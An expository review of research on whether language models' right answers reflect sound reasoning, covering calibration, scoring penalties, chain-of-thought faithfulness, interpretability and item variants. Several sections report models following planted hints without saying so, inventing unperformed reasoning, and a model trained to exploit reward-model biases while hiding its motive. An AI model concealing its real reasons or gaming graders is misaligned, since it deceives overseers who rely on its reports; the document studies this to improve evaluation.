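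Grading errors distorted earlier versions of this study, which reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. The grading program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognize the right name inside a longer sentence. After Cacioli corrected the grading, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its confidence fell from first to third in informativeness. The link between lower accuracy and more informative confidence weakened on the trivia questions and vanished on the second set of questions. All four models are small and date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current frontier models.

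### Stable answers to a graduate economics exam

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested whether models stay consistent when misled. The test used 60 unpublished graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one answer that a grader could check. Akimitsu wrote a second version of each problem with an added passage, typically about 37 words, that looked relevant but had no bearing on the solution. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, with and without a request for an explanation.

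When the prompt asked for an explanation, the results were:

| | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Right reasoning | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Consistency over five runs (1 = no change of answer) | 0.878 | 0.869 |

Accuracy fell by 13 percentage points while consistency barely changed. An evaluator who measured confidence by agreement across runs would have found the models about as confident as before. Checking whether each answer followed from its reasoning would not have revealed the problem either, but checking the reasoning against a worked solution would have, because the share of responses with sound reasoning fell almost as much as accuracy did.

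Akimitsu set the temperature to zero, which tends to make answers repeat even when a model is unsure, although some of the models ignore that setting. High consistency is therefore weaker evidence of confidence here than it would be at a higher temperature.

The study also concludes that models without a reasoning mode repeat a single wrong answer across runs, while models that reason by default change their answers. The evidence for this is weak. The passage raised consistency by about 0.017 for the first group and lowered it by 0.015 for the second, on a scale where one change of answer in five runs lowers the score by 0.2. Only five models had no reasoning mode, and the score measures consistency on right answers as well as wrong ones.

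In a separate prompt, the models rated how hard each problem was without solving it. They rated the versions with the irrelevant passage as slightly easier, by 0.18 points on a ten-point scale, but a difference that size could be chance (*p* = 0.07). A difficulty rating is also not a confidence rating for a particular answer, so "more confident" in the title overstates the result. The evidence is firmer that the passage did more harm on problems the models had rated easier. It reduced accuracy by 18 points on the easiest quarter of problems and by 6 points on the hardest quarter.

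### Penalties for wrong guesses

A test can also penalize wrong guesses. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried several scoring rules from education on 31 models, with 1,000 multiple-choice items from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Under negative marking, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1/(*n* − 1) points on an item with *n* options, and the model can abstain for 0. With four options, a blind guess earns 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0 points on average, the same as abstaining.

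Confidence-based marking asks for a confidence level as well:

| Confidence level | Right | Wrong | Best choice if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 | below 67% |
| Medium | +2 | −2 | 67–80% |
| High | +3 | −6 | above 80% |

The last column follows from the points. If *p* is the chance of being right, an answer earns on average *p* at low confidence, 4*p* − 2 at medium and 9*p* − 6 at high. Medium overtakes low at *p* = 2/3, and high overtakes medium at *p* = 4/5. A model that knows how often it is right and aims for the highest expected score therefore has no reason to exaggerate its confidence.

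Negative marking and confidence-based marking hardly changed the ranking of the models. On ARC, their rank correlations with ordinary scoring were 0.94 and 0.95, while just rewording the ordinary instructions gave 0.93. Asking models to list the incorrect options changed the ranking more, with a correlation of 0.80.

Under these rules, GPT models rarely abstained and usually stated high confidence, while Command R+, an older model from Cohere, abstained most often. Abstaining doesn't seem to have improved its score. On MMLU, it got 75.1% right under ordinary scoring. Had it answered every item with that accuracy under negative marking, it would have scored 0.751 − 0.249/3, or about 0.67, but it scored 0.62. It probably abstained on many questions that it would have got right, though the different prompt may also have changed some answers. On SuperGPQA, the hardest of the three benchmarks,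 models generally abstained more and stated lower confidence, so their abstentions and confidence ratings do reflect difficulty to some extent.

### Confident shortcuts

All of these methods rely on signs of uncertainty, which may be absent when a model uses a shortcut. An answer that was memorised, or chosen because it is the longest option, can have a high token probability and be the same in every run. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same right answer about the water container in every run, although it usually misdescribed the picture.

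Scoring penalties also fail to distinguish a shortcut from real knowledge when both are equally accurate on the test. At high confidence, a shortcut that works on 95% of the items averages 9 × 0.95 − 6 = 2.55 of a possible 3 points per item, the same as real knowledge with that accuracy. A pupil who is certain that he can simplify fractions by crossing out matching digits gets full marks on 16/64 and the few other fractions where that works. He loses 6 points on each fraction where it doesn't work, but only if the test includes such fractions.

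## Whether the stated reason produced the answer

Suppose a pupil copies 1/4 from his neighbour as the answer to 16/64 and then has to justify it. He sees that 16 goes into 64 four times, and writes that he divided the top and bottom by 16. He would get full marks on a two-tier item because his reason is correct and leads to 1/4, even though he didn't use it to get his answer.

A reason tier runs together three questions:

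- Is the reason correct?
- Does it support the answer given?
- Did it produce the answer?

A stated reason is faithful if it produced the answer, whether or not the reason is correct. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, and says so, gives a faithful but incorrect reason. If a language model recalls a memorised answer and then writes a textbook derivation, the derivation is correct but unfaithful, because the model didn't use it to reach the answer.

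A valid derivation supports the answer even if the pupil copied from someone else. But a teacher who wants to predict how the pupil will do alone needs to know whether he can find a common factor himself.

In the ConceptARC study, Beger and colleagues found that the models' grids matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases they examined. The match held for wrong grids too, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. But it only shows that the rule supports the grid. The models gave both in their final answer, after a chain of thought, and both could have come from earlier reasoning that the rule doesn't describe. Beger and colleagues treat the match as evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning, but acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

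### What a faithful reason has to include

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call a reason faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They break this into four conditions and help explain them with the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model works out that the hypotenuse is 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

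- **Causal relevance:** each step matters. If the model would still answer 30 after writing that the hypotenuse is *not* 13, that step was idle.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer depends on the reasoning. If someone adds the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" to the question and the model copies 32 without mentioning it, the geometry didn't determine the answer.
- **Completeness:** the reason discloses every critical factor, though not every internal computation.
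- **Soundness:** the steps meet the normal standards of correct reasoning.

Barez and colleagues call these conditions jointly necessary but also write that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason incorrectly. The second statement is better, because if soundness were required, no account of mistaken reasoning could be faithful.

Many researchers don't check whether the stated reason produced the answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought methods from 2024 and 2025, and 21.7% of them relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's internal computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

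### People misreport their reasons too

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't report what influenced them. In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered unrelated questions. For example, some learned "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, with "Tide" as the target word. On average, memorising such a pair doubled the share of students who gave the target word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third said that the words had probably had an effect.

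In another study, passers-by picked which of four identical pairs of stockings they thought was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by naming something that would plausibly cause it, rather than by recalling the actual cause. People who only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as its participants reported, which supports this conclusion. On this view, a report is right when the real cause also happens to be a plausible one.

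Individual reports may be more accurate than the totals suggest. If 20% of students say "Tide" with the cue and 10% say it without, about half of those who said it with the cue would have said it anyway, and their mother's detergent may be the true reason. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the cue may have been only one of several causes, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. They also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. Their studies show that such reports are unreliable, but not that people never know their reasons. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) described Nisbett and Wilson's article as perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but found no experimental programme that continued its work.

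The students Griffard and Wandersee listened to could say that they were choosing reasons by test-taking strategy, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave the wrong cause even when asked directly.

### Planted hints

Researchers test language models in much the same way as Nisbett and Wilson tested the students with word pairs. A hint experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
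2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the stated reasons in those cases mention the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would mention what had influenced their answers. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models often picked that letter, and when it was the wrong answer their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested models trained to write long chains of thought, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25%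 of the cases where it had followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 498 questions with 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The hints pointed to a wrong option. The five kinds of hint that added text to the question made the models switch to that option in 10,276 runs, just over a third of the total. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the chains of thought from these runs and found that 69.7% acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not strongly related to model size.

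Young also graded the same texts by a second method, which searched for key words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models:

| Content of the hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to key words and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
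| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion because the two methods count different things. The key-word search accepts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. If a model writes that the professor favours B, but then works through the problem and settles on B for other stated reasons, only the key-word search would count it. The method also changes the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the key-word search, with 98.9%, and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%.

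DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. A rate from a hint experiment therefore depends on the hints and the grader as well as the model.

Some answers may also have switched by chance. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for students who would have said "Tide" anyway, but Young counts every switch. A sixth kind of hint, which added no text and only moved the target option to first place, gives a rough estimate of how many switches were chance. Models switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs. If all of those switches were chance, about 186 of the 650 switches in the first row of the table would be too. The roughly 231 acknowledgements would then be 50% of the remaining 464 switches, instead of 35.5% of all 650. The correction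 is smaller for the other four hints, which caused many more switches.

Most of these experiments use hints that lead to wrong answers, which an answer key would already reveal. A hint that leads to the right answer produces a false positive, and models may disclose such hints much less often. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

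### Reversed questions

Few real questions contain a planted hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasons in answers to plainly worded questions by asking each question in both directions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*).

One pair of questions concerns the Ajay River, in India, and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. In the published example, its stated reason was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. This time its stated reason was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The first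 reason is correct and supports the answer, so a reason tier would pass it. But if that reason had produced the answer, it should also have produced a "yes" when the places were swapped.

The researchers gave 15 models 4,834 such pairs, with ten attempts per question. They flagged a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. This flagged 13.5% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance. Reasoning models generally did better, though a longer allowance slightly raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate. With the longer allowance, it made up grounds for answering some obscure questions that it had previously declined to answer.

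In some of these pairs, the model may be reasoning honestly from different facts, because changing the order of the names may change which facts it recalls. For the median model, only the facts changed in 52% of the flagged pairs, as when a model gave two release dates for one film. In another 18%, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found traces of the lean towards "yes" or "no" in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

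They then examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics contest. One problem asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find every *n* for which 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The model tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, then claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every *n* above 1. This conclusion was correct, but the model had not done the examination. As with the miracle steps described earlier, a grader can reject this reasoning as invalid without knowing where the answer came from. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting an answer than for certifying one.

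### Incomplete reasons and false ones

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that researchers who run hint experiments mistake an incomplete reason for a false one. A model performs a very large number of simultaneous operations, so any account of them in a few sentences has to leave things out. A hint may also change how the model reasons, so that its written reasoning does lead to the answer without mentioning the hint.

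They tested this on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model had followed a hint without mentioning it, they replaced its whole chain of thought with three dots. In many settings the answer then changed in more than 20% of cases, and in 60% for one model and hint, so the written reasoning was contributing to the answers that changed.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses per question. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that single responses omit the hint for brevity. This reading is generous, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of independent attempts would also have a nearly 90% chance over 16. The other two models stayed below 50%, and for hints hidden in metadata or visual marks, more attempts made little difference.

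A reason that leaves out one influence among several is incomplete rather than false, and it is unfair to call it a fabrication. But an omission can hinder the detection of right answers held for wrong reasons as much as a falsehood can. The pupil who copied 1/4 may truthfully report that he divided by 16, but leave out that he had already seen his neighbour's answer.

### Reasoning the model needs

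An evaluator can also cut the reasoning short and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) truncated chains of thought after each sentence and recorded the model's answer at each point. If the answer stops changing after the second of ten sentences, the other eight probably didn't produce it. The study calls such reasoning post hoc but notes that it can still be faithful, since the model might carry out the same steps internally before writing them down. How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied a good deal from task to task.

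A model that can't solve a problem without writing out the steps has to put something useful in its chain of thought. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, builds on this point. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, each with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers that the models could hardly guess, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. Clues in earlier experiments were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything, so METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002.

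METR collected 21,272 runs with clues that the models could use only by reasoning in writing. In only three runs, the model plausibly neither showed the steps from the clue to the answer nor mentioned the clue. This standard is relaxed because showing the steps is enough. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model that claims to have seen the numbers in a dream and then calculates 23 counts as faithful. When METR required an explicit mention of the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

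An evaluator may be able to tell from the visible steps alone whether an answer relied on a clue. OpenAI's o3 read the problems and the chains of thought, without seeing whether a clue had been given, and judged which answers relied on one. It detected 99.3% of the answers that did and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It still detected 99% when the clues were the simplest.

These are impressive results, but the task was easier than the one most evaluators face. The answers that used a clue were all to problems the model couldn't solve, while the others were to problems it had solved at least once, so failed attempts at a solution may have revealed which answers used a clue. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, most of which they otherwise ignored. If only 1% of answers relied on a clue, about one in five flags from a detector with these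 error rates would be correct.

The shortcuts in ordinary tests resemble METR's simple clues more than its hard ones. Recalling a memorised answer or picking the longest option takes no written reasoning, so a model can do either without showing it in the chain of thought.

### Looking inside the model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to observe directly how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, reaches its answers. They built a replacement model that imitates the original but is made of more interpretable parts, called features. A feature might be active when a text mentions Texas, or when a number ends in 6. The researchers traced how these features influenced one another to produce an answer. They then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to check whether the answer changed as predicted.

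Researchers found that a language model used two parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other found the last digit from a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When asked how it got 95, the model instead said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

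That explanation describes a correct way to reach 95, but not the process the researchers found. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Its reply resembles the reports of Nisbett and Wilson's participants in being a plausible account of how someone would do the task. The reply is also partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. The model gave this explanation after a one-word answer, so we can infer little from it about cases where a model writes out the carrying first and can then use what it has written.

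In a second example, the model was asked for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. The user suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but internally it got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to match. On a similar problem that required only the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root correctly whatever the user suggested.

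This kind of evidence can establish that a particular process contributed to an answer, especially when changing a feature changes the answer. The last-digit feature is also active in journal citations, where the model adds a volume number to a founding year. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The method gives much weaker evidence that a process was absent than that one was present. It gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then captured a small part of what the model was doing. They did not find carrying in the addition example, but it could have been among the computations they couldn't see. A few selected examples also don't show how often a model's explanations are unfaithful.

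The findings also show that a stated reason can be only partly responsible for an answer. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but a direct association between Dallas and Austin also raised the probability of the answer. If the model had explained that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, it would have left out the effect of that association. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied.

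### Rewarding good-looking reasons

A stated reason is useful evidence only if a model that derives its answers tends to write different reasons from one that uses a shortcut. Training can remove that difference. Suppose a model gets half of its right answers from a shortcut. At first, it gives sound-looking reasons for 90% of the derived answers and 30% of the shortcut ones, so 75% of the right answers with sound-looking reasons are derived. The developer then rewards reasons that graders like, and the rates rise to 95% and 90%. Now 51% of the right answers with sound-looking reasons are derived. The share of right answers without sound-looking reasons has fallen from 40% to 7.5%, although the model still gets half of its right answers from the shortcut.

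Penalising a model for stating a bad reason has a similar effect. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores responses during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The training also penalised any mention of these biases, and the model then did not reveal its motive when asked. Features related to the biases were nevertheless active in all 100 test conversations. Suppressing them cut the probability that the model would add such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The result shows what such training can do, but not how common the problem is, because the model was built to have a hidden motive.

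Rewarding only the final answer doesn't ensure that models state their real reasons either. In Anthropic's 2025 hint study, according to Young, reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, but the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They received the same reward whether they mentioned it or not.

Some training seems to help. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Turpin and colleagues trained models to mention such influences, which reduced undetected cases from 88% to 6%. Zaman and Srivastava warn that such training may teach models to mention hints without making the rest of their reasoning more faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest penalising a model that gives the same answer to a question and its reverse, which would reward consistent behaviour instead of convincing text.

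### Which text the grader sees

A model's response can contain a chain of thought, a summary of it, and an explanation in the final answer, but many products show only the summary and the final answer. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero.

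Young suggests that models recognise the influence of the hint and systematically suppress it in their answers. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask what had influenced them, so a short final answer didn't need to mention a professor. Asking the models directly, as Nisbett and Wilson asked their participants about the word pairs, would help to separate the two explanations.

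A summary of the model's chain of thought adds another source of error. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, the model may never have written about the hint, or the summary may have left it out. A summary can make the reasoning look sounder than it was by omitting a failed attempt or hiding an invalid step. It can also omit a valid step and create a gap that the original didn't have. An evaluator who has only the summary can still judge whether the stated reason is correct and supports the answer, but can't tell whether the chain of thought even contained that reason.

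## Subquestions and altered items: checks that need no stated reason

An evaluator who doesn't trust a stated reason, or can't see one, can ask more questions and infer the method from the pattern of answers. For example, a pupil who simplifies fractions by crossing out matching digits correctly reduces 16/64 to 1/4, but he also reduces 12/24 to 1/4, so a teacher can spot his method without asking him to explain it. The extra questions can be subquestions, which test the separate ideas behind an item, or variants of the item itself.

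### Subquestions in a physics test

The Force Concept Inventory is a mechanics test with 30 multiple-choice questions. Many of the wrong options reflect everyday ideas about motion, such as the belief that a moving object must have a force pushing it. In interviews with Japanese students, researchers found three questions that some students answered correctly using clearly faulty reasoning.

In question 7, someone swings a steel ball in a horizontal circle on a string, and the string breaks. The student must choose the path the ball then follows, seen from above. The ball continues in a straight line in the direction it was moving, because no horizontal force acts on it any more. Some students chose this path because they thought a force was pushing the ball that way. Question 6 is similar.

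In question 16, a car pushes a truck at constant speed, and the student compares the car's force on the truck with the truck's force on the car. The two are equal by Newton's third law, which holds whenever two objects push on each other. Some students instead argued that the forces must balance because the speed is constant, but that misapplies the first law, which is about the forces on a single object. If the car were speeding up, the two forces would still be equal, but the students' argument would no longer apply. In one interview study, eight in ten correct answers to this question relied on the faulty argument.

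Yasuda and colleagues wrote two subquestions for each of these three questions. Those for question 7 ask for the directions of the force on the ball and of its velocity just after the string breaks. A student who thinks that a force pushes the ball along will give the same direction for both, but the correct answer is that no horizontal force acts on the ball. The researchers also wrote four subquestions for question 5, where the interviews had revealed no faulty reasoning.

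They gave the extended test to 1,145 students at four Japanese universities in 2015 and 2017, and 1,110 of the responses were usable. A correct answer counted as a true positive only if the student also got all of its subquestions right, and otherwise as a false positive. For each question, among students with the same total score,

*P*(raw) = *P*(true positive) + *P*(false positive)

where *P*(raw) is the share who chose the correct answer. These are the false positives among students who scored 15 out of 30:

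| Question | Students who got it right but missed a subquestion |
|---|---|
| 5 (forces on a ball in a channel) | 11% |
| 6 (similar to question 7) | 57% |
| 7 (ball on a string) | 62% |
| 16 (car and truck) | 55% |

Together they total 1.85 points, or 12% of a score of 15. For scores from 10 to 19, the share ranged from about 16% down to 12%, which Yasuda and colleagues summarise as roughly 10% of a middling score. For students with full marks, it was about 2%.

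The other 26 questions must also produce some false positives, if only from lucky guesses. In *Towards quantification of the FCI's validity* (2017), Hull, Yasuda and colleagues extrapolated from question 5 to those 26 and estimated that a student's true score can be less than half the raw score. Their estimate assumes that question 5 is typical of the others, but nobody had yet written subquestions for them.

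The formula also counts every slip on a subquestion as a lack of understanding. If a student who understands the physics has a 5% chance of slipping on each subquestion, she will miss at least one of two about 10% of the time and at least one of four about 19% of the time. But slips are unlikely to explain most of the result for question 7. If everyone who scored 15 had answered it correctly and understood it, they would have had to slip on 38% of the subquestions to produce the 62% false-positive rate.

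A student can also get the subquestions right by faulty reasoning. Yasuda and colleagues expect this to be more common than slips, which would make their estimate too low. They did not measure this for the subquestions, but infer it from the main questions, where false positives are more common than false negatives.

Hull, Yasuda and Mae (2024), in *A methodology for generating subquestions for the Force Concept Inventory*, explain how they turn a faulty argument into a subquestion. In question 15, which uses the same car and truck, a student correctly answered that the forces are equal, but reasoned that this was because the vehicles were connected and moving at the same speed. So the researchers wrote a subquestion about a collision between two objects moving in opposite directions at different speeds. They considered also making the faster object heavier, but decided against it because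 the student had said nothing about mass. That was sensible, because if the masses had differed, a wrong answer could have come from a mistaken idea about mass instead.

### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues applied a related check to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then had to use them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that the lines didn't rhyme.

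The test is based on the idea that people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set a keystone. In their notation, *f*\* is the correct interpretation of a concept, and a set *S* is a keystone if any *human* interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* must be *f*\*. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* but not everywhere. This can happen only if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, in which case an exam written for people is not a valid test of a model.

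The researchers used the definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it still failed on average 40% of the time at writing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. The models misjudged whether an example fit the concept about 28% of the time. The published rate for this task is 55% because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 100% would mean chance performance.

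A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to this doubling and halves all three rates. But Mancoridis and colleagues state that they doubled the rates only for tasks where guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Writing and editing aren't such tasks, so the 40% figures probably need no correction.

The post's other objections are stronger. Students memorise definitions too, so a correct definition doesn't prove that a person understands the concept, and the study had no human participants to show how large the gap is for people. The tasks also differ from the physics subquestions. Knowing the direction of the force is only part of solving the ball problem, so a student who gets it wrong has probably not solved the problem properly. Writing a sonnet takes more skill than defining one, so a failure may show only that the writer lacks that skill. Judging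 examples is a fairer test of the concept, and the models did better at it.

The gap also depends heavily on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what characters in a story know or believe with how well they use this to answer questions about behaviour. On SimpleToM, a Llama model scored 99.4% on recognising mental states and 27.5% on applying them. On OpenToM, the gaps ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points, and on a third benchmark a Qwen model was better at applying than at recognising. The researchers also closed part of the gap, so the models had some ability that the original test had not brought out.

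### Building a variant

To build a variant, the test writer works out which shortcut might give the right answer, then changes the item so that the shortcut and the sound method give different answers. Changing 16/64 to 19/95 would be useless, because crossing out the nines still gives the right answer, 1/5. Changing it to 12/24 works, because crossing out the twos gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. An answer of 1/4 also suggests that the pupil used this shortcut, since a careless pupil with a sound method would be unlikely to make exactly that mistake.

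Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, required this kind of disagreement in their harder mechanics problems. They calculated what the known textbook shortcuts would give, and kept a problem only if each shortcut missed at least one of the required answers by more than 10%. One type of problem concerns a curved strip, clamped at both ends, that snaps through when pushed in the middle. In one instance, a common simplification comes within 0.3% of the critical force but misses the bending moment at the clamp by 68%. A problem that asked only for the force could not distinguish the simplification from the correct method. Most of the wrong answers that the study's middling models gave to the harder problems matched a known shortcut.

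One variant is rarely enough, because a shortcut can work on some variants by luck. A shortcut that works on 60% of variants passes five in a row about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Using more variants catches more shortcuts but also fails more solvers that use the right method. If such a solver gets 98% of variants right, it will miss at least one of ten about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

| Pass mark | Shortcut that works on 60% of variants passes | Sound solver who is right 98% of the time fails |
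|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 10% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.6% | 18% |
| 9 of 10 | 5% | 2% |

Allowing one mistake in ten is therefore better on both counts than requiring five out of five. These figures assume that success on one variant is independent of success on another, which is often false when a model uses a shortcut. For example, ten versions of the truck question, all at constant speed, would detect the faulty argument no better than one.

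A variant can also be harder than the original. GSM-Symbolic (2024) took 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K and made 50 new versions of each by changing names and numbers. Accuracy fell for all 25 models tested, and the researchers suggested that the models had limited logical reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change for only eight. They also found that the new versions tended to use larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder and explained half of those eight changes. The other 12 models may still have been somewhat worse, since a modest drop is hard to establish with only 100 original problems.

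### Ten inputs for one rule

Grid puzzles are easy to vary because one rule can apply to any number of grids. Beger and colleagues had to read the models' stated rules to find the ones that fitted the examples by accident. Many of those rules would give wrong answers if tested on enough new grids.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates such puzzles. The researchers used it to create ConceptARC-100, which has 1,600 puzzles covering the same 16 concepts as ConceptARC. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test grids. The researchers checked all the puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had an inconsistent rule or ambiguous examples.

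The tests covered only open-weight models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids on average. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%.

If the model had the same independent 63.5% chance on every grid, it would solve all ten for about 1% of the puzzles. If it either found the full rule and applied it perfectly or solved nothing, it would solve all ten for 63.5% of them. The actual result is between these extremes. For about 70% of the puzzles, the model solved some grids and failed others, and it averaged 5.8 out of ten on those puzzles.

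A partial rule could explain this. For example, a rule that removes the smallest shape may happen to remove the top one in six grids out of ten. A correct rule applied imperfectly could also explain it, because a single wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. A model that uses the correct rule and gets each cell right 99.5% of the time would get only 61% of 100-cell grids entirely right. The gap between 63% and 23% therefore shows that the model is unreliable, but not that it has the wrong rule.

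Some indirect evidence supports partial rules. Beger and colleagues found that other, mostly stronger models nearly always produced grids that followed the rules they had stated, which suggests that applying a rule was not their main problem with text puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small model, VARC, on the puzzles' worked examples. It solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles when trained on three examples per puzzle, and for 58.3% when trained on 24. Three examples apparently left VARC with too many rules to choose from, but the same may not be true of a large model that has learned a great deal before it sees the puzzle.

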